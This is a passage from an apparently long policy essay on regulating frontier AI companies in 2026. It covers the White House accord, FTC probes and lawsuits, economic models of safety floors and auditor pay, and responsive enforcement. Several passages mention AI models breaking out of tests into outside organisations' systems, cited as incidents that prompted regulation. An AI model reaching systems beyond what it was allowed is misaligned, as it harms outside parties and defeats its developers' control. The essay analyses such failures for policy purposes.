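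The federal government responded with an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord created no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

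The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any auditing had been done.

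The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a less friendly approach. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun investigating both companies that summer for possible violations and had demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later in October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is investigating under existing law and had not restricted anyone's development by early December.

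Private plaintiffs made the harshest demand. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would affect the five companies in much the same way as a government crackdown, but the suit reflects the wishes of some campaigners and is little evidence of what the government intends.

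The lack of a crackdown so far is weak evidence about what would happen after a disaster. The incidents of 2026 were more like the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant than the accident at Three Mile Island. The political pressure Scholz described follows a catastrophe the public can see. The accord also leaves room for a tougher response, since its text mentions that the government may eventually turn the measures into law.

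### Careful and careless companies under the same rules

None of these measures systematically rewards a company for being careful. The state laws distinguish between companies mainly by size. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, says New York's requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's main requirements use the same threshold. Above that threshold, a company with an excellent record has the same duties as one with a poor record.

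Giving every company the same duties can still reduce the advantage of being careless. Suppose a law requires companies to publish a framework and report incidents. Complying costs a careless company $5 million a year, while a careful company that already does most of this work pays an extra $1 million. The law then reduces the careless company's cost advantage by $4 million a year. A ban on releasing new models would not reduce that advantage.

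The size of the penalties limits this effect. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. If the state caught one violation in four, a $1 million fine would deter only violations that saved the company less than $250,000. The laws may still work through publicity or by giving courts and investors better information.

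The White House Accord also applies uniform controls. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, accepted the same four layers of control as companies whose models had entered outside systems. Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments for giving identical duties to very different businesses. But uniform controls are easier to defend for the companies that develop the leading models, because similar failures at three of them suggest a weakness in how the whole industry tests its models.

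Those failures also make it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Anthropic is the industry's most prominent advocate of caution, yet it reported four incidents of its own. A high count could mean that a company is careless, tests more, or is more honest about what it finds.

The FTC's inquiry can target individual companies, so the agency could in principle treat careful ones better. But it may rely on whatever companies have disclosed and therefore find the most fault with the cooperative ones, which in Scholz's model weakens the reason to comply. An agency that punishes deceptive statements may also find it easier to build a case against a company that has made specific promises, which would give companies a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. State laws that require every large developer to report incidents reduce the first problem, because failing to report is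 then a violation too.

### How companies responded to the regulation they expected

So far there is little sign that companies have cut safety investment because they fear a crackdown. Anthropic says it stopped promising to adopt the most expensive safeguards on its own because it concluded that federal action was moving slowly. It had hoped that governments would require strong safeguards of every company by the time its models became dangerous enough to need them. Williams and Freund reply that a company with this view should push harder for regulation.

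The prospect of regulation may also have encouraged companies to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, when California and New York were turning similar documents into legal requirements. But the Seoul commitments had already called for frameworks, so it is unclear how many companies were anticipating a law. Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks that companies had written voluntarily.

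Under the old version of Anthropic's policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have committed the company to costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund note that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to make the declaration. Anthropic imposed these restrictions on itself, but a government would create the same incentive if it tied severe restrictions to a company's own test results.

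Lawsuits could discourage candour too. The plaintiffs in the Public Citizen case cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives who expect their warnings to be used in court may give fewer of them or skip certain studies. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and Anthropic, for one, has continued to publish alarming assessments. In its prospectus, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu.

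### Too slow or already too restrictive

People who think government is too slow can point to the gap between the risks companies describe and the rules that bind them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) includes companies' voluntary commitments in its comparison of governance systems because, in practice, those commitments govern the most capable models. The White House announced its accord after several companies had lost control of models in testing, yet the accord left compliance to the companies. Amodei, whose company signed it, called it only "a start" and has since proposed legislation that would require testing and audits.

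Secrecy adds to this concern. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the federal government set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. In September a group of organisations complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the review framework was confidential, and urged the president to publish it. If the criteria are secret, neither the public nor rival companies can tell whether the reviews treat careful developers better than careless ones.

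People who worry about too much regulation are partly worried about competition. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes fears among some administration officials, business executives and supporters of open models that new rules would give the leading AI companies too much power. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called the push for oversight "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Strict rules might also restrict or ban the cheaper Chinese models that many US businesses use.

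Trump has also cited national competition, saying he won't stifle AI because whoever wins the AI race wins overall. He points to legal liability as the check on companies that fail to make their products safe. In 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, also endorsed light regulation, backing non-binding principles that favour sector-specific rules and discourage new regulatory agencies.

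These objections apply better to proposals than to the laws already in place. The New York and California laws exempt small developers from their main requirements, and large developers mostly have to disclose information. Compliance still costs money, and companies that operate in several states must track different deadlines. For example, they have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. But to show that these laws are over-regulation, critics would need evidence that their cost exceeds the harm they prevent, and the laws are too new for either figure to exist.

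The case that government is too slow is stronger at the federal level, where companies can still abandon their safety commitments without breaking any law written for advanced AI. But a harsher response wouldn't necessarily be better. Public Citizen's suit seeks a halt for every company, while the White House's approach is to trust every company, and neither would give a developer much reason to be more careful than its rivals.

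## Safety floors and where in the supply chain to place them

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires of a product or its developer. It lets companies keep developing AI, but none can gain an advantage by doing less than the minimum. Governments must decide how high to set the floor and which companies it should bind, from the developer of a model to the business that sells the finished product. In at least one theoretical model, a floor at the wrong point in the supply chain makes products less safe.

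### How a floor ends the race

In the first two-firm example, an enforced law requiring care would remove the payoff of 8 for being the only careless firm, and each firm would earn 6 instead of 3. Even firms that are cutting their own testing should therefore support such a law, as long as inspections and paperwork cost each of them less than 3.

A safety floor stops firms from undercutting each other below the floor, but not above it. Suppose two firms would jointly choose a safety level of 8 out of 10, but competition drives them down to 3. A floor of 5 raises both to 5, and competition will probably keep them there. A floor of 9 is higher than is best for the firms, though it may still be worthwhile for the public. In the low-risk races that Han and colleagues describe, any binding floor would be over-regulation by their measure.

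### Dividing the work between two firms

Many AI products pass through more than one company. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model what happens when a regulator sets a safety floor for the developer, the specialist or both.

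The regulator announces the floors, and then the two firms bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer brings the model to some level of safety. The specialist sees that level and decides how far to raise it. The product then goes on sale, and the firms split the revenue as agreed. If either firm walks away instead of investing, both earn nothing. Penalties are strict enough that neither firm ignores a floor.

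In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, and customers pay more for a safer product. If the developer brings safety to β₀, the specialist raises it to β₁, and the developer's share of revenue is δ, their payoffs are

developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the firms' costs. Because costs are quadratic, a firm that does twice as much safety work pays four times as much, so dividing the work costs less than leaving it all to one firm.

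Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety then earns the specialist 0.5, while the cost of adding a little more rises with the amount it has already added. The specialist therefore stops after adding 0.25 units, however much the developer added. The developer also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or about 0.19.

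Both firms would do better with more safety. Each unit of safety earns them 1 in total, but each firm considers only its own half when deciding how much to add. If each added 0.5 units, final safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25. They couldn't get there with a simple promise, because the supplier and its customer are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist could earn 0.31 by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.13.

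The table shows how different floors change the result when the firms split revenue equally. The first and last rows are Laufer and colleagues' example, and the others follow from their formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
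| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows a weak floor making the product less safe than it would be with no floor. Without a floor, a developer that did no safety work would earn only 0.13, because the specialist would still add just 0.25. A floor of 0.4 forces the specialist to bring the product up to that level, so the developer can do no safety work and still collect half the revenue, which earns it 0.20 instead of 0.19.

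If the two firms split the revenue equally, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A lower floor guarantees the developer too little revenue to justify the change, and a higher one makes the product safer than it would be without regulation. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety whenever costs are quadratic and both firms get a share of the revenue. The harmful range is narrower when the developer's share is smaller. If the developer gets only 20%, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

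In the paper's example of a safety floor that backfires, the firms learn the floor and then choose the revenue split that maximises their combined payoff. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist then lowers safety only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but the developer takes 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

A strong floor on the specialist alone raises safety, as the third row shows, but the developer does only enough work to keep the specialist from walking away. A floor on the developer alone also raises safety, at the developer's expense. With floors on both, safety doubles and each firm earns a third more than it would without regulation. The floors act as a commitment device, because each firm can rely on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

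Floors on both firms can still be too high. If each firm does half the work, a final safety level of up to 1.5 leaves both at least as well off as they would be without regulation. Above 2, they would lose money, so there would be no product.

Laufer and colleagues also solved a version of their model that includes both safety and performance, for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares. Both firms gained when the floors constrained them about equally, but safety fell when a weak floor constrained mainly the specialist. When only the specialist faced a floor, the developer invested in performance and left safety to the specialist.

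These results come from a theoretical model, not from data on how companies behave, and the model's units don't correspond to dollars or accidents. The model also assumes that safer products earn more. If customers can't see a danger, companies may do little about it without regulation, so there is little safety for a weak floor to reduce. The risk of a weak floor backfiring is therefore a greater concern for visible failures, such as a chatbot that insults customers, than for hidden ones, such as poor protection against the theft of an AI model.

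### Rules for developers, rules for specialists and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, one developer serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The developer does some safety training and negotiates a fee with each agency, which can then add training of its own.

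Tsoy found that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The developer may invest too little, because its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately.

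A weak floor on the agencies doesn't backfire in this model. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of training costs an agency the same as the last, so the agency makes up any shortfall in the developer's work until it reaches its own target. A floor below that target changes nothing. The developer also negotiates its fees after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it leaves more for the agencies to do.

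This suggests that, before setting a floor for specialists alone, a regulator should find out whether developers and specialists agree on prices before anyone knows how safe the model is, and whether specialists correct a weak model only when the law makes them. Both conditions make such a floor more likely to backfire. If the regulator doesn't know whether they hold, a floor for both developers and specialists is safer.

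In Tsoy's model, a rule for developers may also leave the final product no safer. Suppose each of ten agencies wants a chatbot with 100 units of safety training. The developer provides 30, and each agency adds 70. If a law makes the developer provide 50, each agency adds only 50, and the total is still 100. The law saves the agencies a combined 200 units of duplicated work. But it would make the chatbots safer only if it required more than 100 units from the developer. A floor of 120 on the finished chatbots would raise their safety directly.

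Subsidies work in a similar way. While the agencies are still adding their own training, a modest subsidy to the developer mostly replaces their work, but a subsidy to the agencies raises total safety. Once the developer does so much that the agencies add nothing, subsidizing the developer is what raises safety. Tsoy notes that subsidies increase both safety and profits but cost public money, while rules cost the government less but reduce profits if they are too strict. Specialists may then stop using AI, or the developer may leave the market.

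Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The case for a floor on developers is stronger for those risks. In the incidents of 2026, models reached external systems during their developers' own tests, so no rule for specialists would have applied. Someone who steals a model also bypasses every safeguard that a specialist has added. But a floor on developers can't ensure that a hospital tests a screening tool on patients like its own.

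The EU's AI Act has rules at both levels of the supply chain. The European Commission has proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. If the EU does, it will temporarily be closer to the case in the table's fourth row, where a floor on the developer alone raises safety less than floors at both levels.

### Quality standards and waiting periods

A government can require an AI system to reach a certain quality before release, or require the company to wait. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, compares these policies. In its model, two firms each decide when to release a system that becomes better and less harmful the longer they work on it, and the first to release gets the larger market share.

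In Qi's main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Without regulation, both firms release after 0.38 units of time, when their systems have reached 32% of the highest possible quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when quality is 93%. A minimum standard of 93% produces exactly that result, because it keeps lower-quality systems off the market and so removes the gain from releasing earlier. A lower standard still helps if it is above 32%.

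Qi argues that a mandatory delay makes matters worse. Under such a rule, a firm must announce that its system is finished, stop improving it, and wait a fixed period before release. Qi expects firms to respond by announcing earlier. With a delay of 0.19, they would freeze their systems at 0.19 and still release them at 0.38, but with a quality of only 17%.

Qi's own payoff formula doesn't support this prediction. A delay that applies equally to both firms reduces the value of every possible announcement date by the same proportion, so the best date doesn't change. The firms would still freeze their systems at 0.38, with the same quality as before, and release them at 0.57. In this example, early releases do more harm than good, so postponing them would help slightly.

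A fixed delay can still reduce quality if a company faces a deadline that the delay doesn't move. Suppose a foreign rival plans to release a system on December 1, and a domestic company subject to a 60-day wait wants to release its own the same day. The domestic company has to freeze its system by October 2, so it loses two months of testing and improvement. Delays are therefore riskier when they apply to only some competitors.

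The harm also depends on firms having to stop work during the delay. Qi acknowledges that a delay would improve quality if they could continue. A regulator could let companies correct safety problems while they wait, as long as someone retests the corrected system.

Waiting can also be useful in ways that Qi's model leaves out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) considers models that can find flaws in software. Defenders have to build and test a repair, while attackers only have to exploit the flaw, so giving both sides the model at the same time helps attackers more. Defenders gain time if they get the model before its general release. The developer chose to give defenders early access in 80% to 95% of the paper's simulations. The simulations use estimates elicited from language models, so they are weak evidence of what real developers would do.

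Standards are the better tool when regulators can measure what they want to require, but for AI they often can't. Qi points out that the EU has struggled to agree on technical standards, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may work like a delay. Anthropic seems to have had the same problem with its own capability thresholds, since its quick tests couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. Where tests are that poor, a government may have to rely on waiting periods, early access for defenders and requirements for how companies do their safety work.

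### The objection that floors protect large companies

Much of the cost of complying with a floor doesn't depend on a company's size. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. A large company might therefore support a floor to keep smaller rivals out.

Critics have accused the leading AI companies of this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big US developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, made a similar accusation in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), pointing out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. The newspaper is not neutral, since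 Chinese developers could lose from US rules. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, also warns of regulatory capture.

Some smaller companies seem to prefer less regulation. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event who were enthusiastic about the White House's hands-off approach. We would expect this if rules burdened small companies most, but founders might also welcome fewer rules if the burden were equal.

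The main reply is that a rule can benefit both its advocates and the public. In Laufer and colleagues' model, floors on both firms double safety and raise both firms' profits, so a company's support for a rule is not by itself a reason to reject it. But the model has no potential competitors, so it can't show whether a floor would keep them out.

Extending the two-firm example shows how the two motives can mix. Suppose that, before compliance costs, each large firm earns 6 when both are careful, or 4.5 if a new competitor enters, and the competitor would earn 2. A simple rule that ensures care costs each company 1, so the competitor enters and the large firms earn 3.5 each. Adding paperwork that does nothing for safety raises the cost to 2.1 per company, so the competitor stays out and the large firms earn 3.9 each. The large firms therefore prefer the wasteful rule to the simple one, and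 prefer either to a careless race, which would earn them 3 each.

The motives of the large firms therefore matter less than the details of the rule. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to outcomes against the public interest. By that definition, critics have to show that a rule harms the public, not just that companies lobbied for it.

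If a safety floor serves the public, serious failures should become less common among the companies it covers than among similar companies it doesn't cover. If it mainly protects large companies, we would expect fewer new competitors and higher prices, but no fewer failures. Large companies' reactions to cheaper ways of complying would also be evidence. A company that only wants its rivals to be careful should welcome a publicly funded testing centre that any start-up could use, while one that wants to keep start-ups out should oppose it. These reactions may be the first evidence available, because there are few leading developers and serious failures are rare.

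Exempting small companies, as the new state laws on advanced AI largely do, weakens the objection. But a small company can also cause great harm, and an exemption lets it compete with larger rivals by doing less on safety. A government could instead base the floor on what a system can do and help small companies pay for the tests.

Keeping competitors out might improve safety, in theory. Qi found that firms release their systems earlier when more firms compete, which agrees with several of the race models. But Qi's measure of welfare doesn't count the lower prices that competition can bring. There is also less reason to limit the number of firms if a well-designed floor can stop them from releasing unsafe systems.

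### How companies and governments shape each other's rules

A floor binds only the companies a government can reach, and companies respond to it in ways that affect what the government does next. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a sequence of choices. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement. Companies can also leave the market.

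Suppose a country's market is worth $100 million a year to an AI company and complying with a safety floor costs $30 million. The company earns $70 million if it complies and $100 million if it evades and the government tolerates it. If it evades and the government enforces the floor, it must comply and pay a $50 million fine, which leaves it $20 million. It will evade if it thinks the chance of enforcement is below 37.5%.

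If the market were worth only $20 million, the company would lose $10 million by complying, so it would leave if it expected strict enforcement. A government that wants its citizens to have the product may then tolerate evasion or drop the floor. But if five countries with markets of that size adopted the same floor, the company could comply once for a market worth $100 million and would have a good reason to stay. Lancieri and colleagues also think that competition over AI may encourage groups of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, but expect differing interests to make this difficult.

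A large market can set the standard for everyone. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple adopted it worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI rules will have the same effect, since Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching some AI products in Europe. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where it clearly benefits them.

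Lancieri and colleagues also point out that capture can produce too little regulation. They say that technology companies prevented enforcement of the EU's privacy law by capturing Ireland's privacy regulator. They also worry that countries' AI rules will eventually converge because companies have persuaded governments everywhere to regulate lightly. Companies that oppose a floor therefore need as much scrutiny as those that ask for one.

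A government that controls access to a large market can influence the products foreign companies sell there, but it has much less influence over what those companies do before they sell anything. A foreign developer could meet a safety floor for its exported products and still take risks with models it trains and uses only at home. Its own government is usually the only one that can easily set a floor for that work.

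## Enforcement that treats careful firms better than careless ones

Every company must meet the same safety floor, but companies that fall below it don't all deserve the same response. One may have tested thoroughly, missed a flaw, and reported it the day after finding it, while another skipped the tests and hid the flaw. A regulator that punishes both equally gives the first company no reward for its care or honesty.

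### Persuasion first, then rising sanctions

Responsive regulation is the best-known theory of how to treat careful and careless firms differently. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed it around 1990, partly from Scholz's work on tit-for-tat enforcement. A responsive regulator begins with persuasion, becomes stricter each time a firm fails to cooperate, and becomes lenient again once the firm corrects the problem.

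Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, arranges enforcement steps as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes. After that it can suspend the firm's licence and finally revoke it.

Scholz assumed that firms only want to keep their costs down. Braithwaite thinks most of them obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and that the same executive may be motivated by profit on one occasion and by responsibility on another. Firms would exploit a regulator that never punished, but constant punishment would destroy their goodwill. It also keeps inspectors in court instead of inspecting, and leads firms to look for loopholes, which the government then tries to close with ever more specific rules.

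The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will seldom dare to use it. Suppose it can revoke a licence worth $1 billion, but would do so for only one serious violation in a thousand. The expected penalty for a violation is then $1 million. If the regulator could also impose a $20 million fine, and would do so for half of serious violations, the expected fine would be $10 million.

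Braithwaite suspects that a severe final step still helps, because it makes persuasion more convincing. Some of the 96 Australian agencies in one study had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. Braithwaite acknowledges that the data couldn't show how well these agencies achieved their goals. An agency that never uses its powers may be very persuasive, or the industry may have captured it.

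The theory suits AI in one respect, because Braithwaite recommends relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a regulator shouldn't have to start with persuasion when a violation could cause a catastrophe.

Braithwaite also proposes a pyramid for whole industries that rises from self-regulation to detailed rules with automatic punishment. The threat of stricter rules gives trade associations a reason to press their members to cooperate, but it also risks a crackdown that punishes careful firms along with careless ones. Escalating against an industry makes sense if most of its members have abused self-regulation. If one firm fails, the regulator should escalate against that firm alone.

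### One incident, two companies

Suppose two AI companies each discover that a model has entered another organisation's system during a test. Company A tells the regulator within three days, hands over its logs and pauses similar tests until it has disconnected them from the internet. The regulator advises on the fix, imposes a small penalty and checks the work three months later. If the fix works, A returns to ordinary supervision.

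Company B does not report the incident, and the regulator hears about it six months later from the organisation whose system the model entered. The regulator fines B heavily without trying persuasion first, and makes it pay for an outside auditor to watch its tests. If B hides another incident, it loses permission to run such tests. A year of full reporting would return B to ordinary supervision, since B would have little reason to reform if it could not get there.

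Companies have a financial reason to report an incident if the penalty for reporting it is lower than the average penalty for hiding it. If the chance of discovery is 25% and the penalty for concealment is $20 million, hiding an incident costs $5 million on average. Complete immunity would persuade companies to report, but it would also give them less reason to prevent incidents. A penalty slightly below $5 million for companies that report would still make reporting cheaper than hiding, while each incident would cost a company almost as much as before. The regulator would then hear about all incidents instead of one in four.

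Reporting an incident can cost a company more than the fine. If publicity and lawsuits cost it $3 million whenever an incident becomes known, hiding the incident costs an average of $5.75 million (25% of $23 million), so the penalty for a company that reports has to be below $2.75 million. But if news of the incident instead brought restrictions costing the company $50 million, hiding it would cost $17.5 million on average and reporting it at least $50 million, so even waiving the whole fine wouldn't make reporting worthwhile. A regulator that wants companies to report incidents therefore has to control what happens after a report, including any new restrictions.

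### Evidence from workplaces and factories

Workplace safety in the United States provides a partial test, because the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the law in some states while others run their own programmes. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz, 1991) compared states and found that enforcement reduced injury rates more when the agency took a cooperative approach.

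The people the rules were meant to protect nevertheless opposed cooperation. Scholz attributes this partly to the difficulty of controlling the officials involved. Outsiders can count fines, but they can't easily tell whether an inspector who imposes none is solving problems or ignoring them. State-level comparisons like this one can also mislead, because a state with good labour relations might have both friendlier inspectors and fewer injuries without one causing the other.

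Evidence from construction points the other way. Morantz's *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization* found that state inspectors seemed to enforce the rules less strictly than federal ones, and that repeat inspections significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement. Tit-for-tat would predict this if firms didn't believe that state inspectors would retaliate. But an inspector's strictness also affects how many violations are recorded, and other researchers have associated state programmes with fewer deaths. *Occupational Safety and Health*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that OSHA lacked enough information to measure how effective the programmes were.

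Inspections might prevent injuries even without punishment. *Can government facilitate cooperation?* proposes that an inspection after a worker's complaint can do this by showing managers that their staff don't trust them. If so, counting penalties would understate what inspectors achieve.

Potoski and Prakash considered how a firm and a regulator can come to trust each other enough to trade leniency for honest self-policing. A firm can signal good faith by having an outside auditor certify that it meets ISO 14001, an international standard that requires a system for managing environmental problems. The government can promise leniency for violations that firms report themselves.

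A signal of care is credible only if copying it would cost careless firms more than they would gain. Suppose certification costs a careful firm $100,000, because it already has most of the procedures, and a careless firm $600,000. If certified firms get lenient treatment worth $400,000, only the careful firm will apply. If the treatment is worth $700,000, both will apply, and the certificate will no longer help the regulator tell them apart.

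ISO 14001 is also an imperfect signal because it covers a firm's management system, not how much the firm pollutes. ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI, has the same limitation, so a developer could follow its procedures faithfully and still release a dangerous model.

### Paying auditors to stay alert

Someone has to find out which firms are careful, and that takes money and effort. Bova and colleagues recommend paying private auditors unless they miss a problem, rather than paying them for each problem they find. They base this on what good and poor auditors would earn.

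In Bova and colleagues' main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a poor one never does. Being a good auditor costs 1 unit, and the government, which can't tell the two kinds apart, offers a payment of 1.2. The table applies their formulas to three ways companies might behave.

| Behaviour of companies | Good auditor, paid per catch | Poor auditor, paid per catch | Good auditor, paid unless it misses | Poor auditor, paid unless it misses |
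|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The top row matters most because companies see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. They behave well when the auditor is good, so a good auditor paid per catch catches nobody and loses 1, however large the bounty is. If the government instead pays the auditor unless it misses something, any payment above 1 makes being good worthwhile.

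The bottom row shows why even this scheme doesn't always work. When companies are careful whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor collects the payment without the expense of good methods. Auditors then become complacent, and some companies become careless again. In the simulations, many but not all auditors invested in good methods.

An auditor paid only through bounties for finding violations also has a reason to exaggerate them, which would hurt careful companies most.

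Bova and colleagues also compared auditors with a government regulator equally good at detection. The regulator made every company careful in races where carelessness hurts the developers as a group, but it also slowed companies in low-risk races. Auditors slowed those companies less because auditors stop investing when they can't deter carelessness, as in the middle row. This advantage depends on measuring welfare mainly by what companies earn. In the paper's illustration for language models, skipping safety work makes companies about four times as fast and carries about a 50% risk of disaster, yet auditing still mostly results in over-regulation. Auditing did much better when the model included harm to outsiders worth 20% of society's gain from having the technology early.

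Two practical limits are more serious for AI. The benefit of paying auditors was smaller with 10 AI companies than with 50, which matters because only a few companies lead the field. Auditors may also refuse to enter a business where one missed violation could ruin them.

Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors, and Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for auditors they think will judge them favourably. The government could offset this by barring an auditor from future work if it misses a serious failure.

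### When users can punish a lax regulator

Public regulators also need a reason to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?*, by Alalawi and colleagues, models a game in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. In their main examples, safety costs a developer 0.5 and being punished costs it 1.5. A regulator receives funding of 4 when users adopt the system. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes a developer.

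The regulator receives its funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so enforcement only costs it money. It therefore doesn't enforce them, and developers save money by skipping safety measures. Users adopt the AI system only if it would be useful to them even if it were unsafe. Heavier punishments don't help, since nobody imposes them.

Suppose the government adds a reward of 2 for each unsafe developer a regulator catches, which leaves the regulator 1.5 after the cost of punishment. If all users adopt AI, regulators do better by enforcing the rules when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. This can create an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because few unsafe developers are left to catch, and developers become unsafe again. A bounty for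 auditors fails for much the same reason.

Users can break the cycle if they know which regulators enforce the rules and reject systems overseen by the others. A regulator then gets its funding, set at 4 in the model, only by enforcing the rules, so it keeps enforcing them even when every developer is safe. This works if enforcement costs less than the funding. When Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, this approach no longer reliably produced safe development. They warn that evaluating advanced AI may well be expensive.

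The remedy also depends on users knowing who regulates the AI they use, and few chatbot users do. Banks and hospitals that buy AI systems could find out, but even they would need public information about the regulator's work, which a confidential review process like the federal government's doesn't provide.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play this game. A single model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played all three roles in each game. The players couldn't communicate, and each game lasted either one round or ten.

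The remedy, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation, had opposite effects on the two models in one-round games. It made GPT-4o more trusting as a user and more compliant as a developer or regulator. With Mistral Large, it mostly led users to reject the system and developers and regulators to ignore their duties, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation fell and then recovered.

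Buscemi and colleagues suspect that both the payoffs and the training data influenced the models' choices, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about people or current AI. They do support the paper's warning against automating regulation, because a government that let a language model decide when to enforce a rule might find that its policy changed when it switched suppliers.

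### Tools for AI companies

#### Protected reporting

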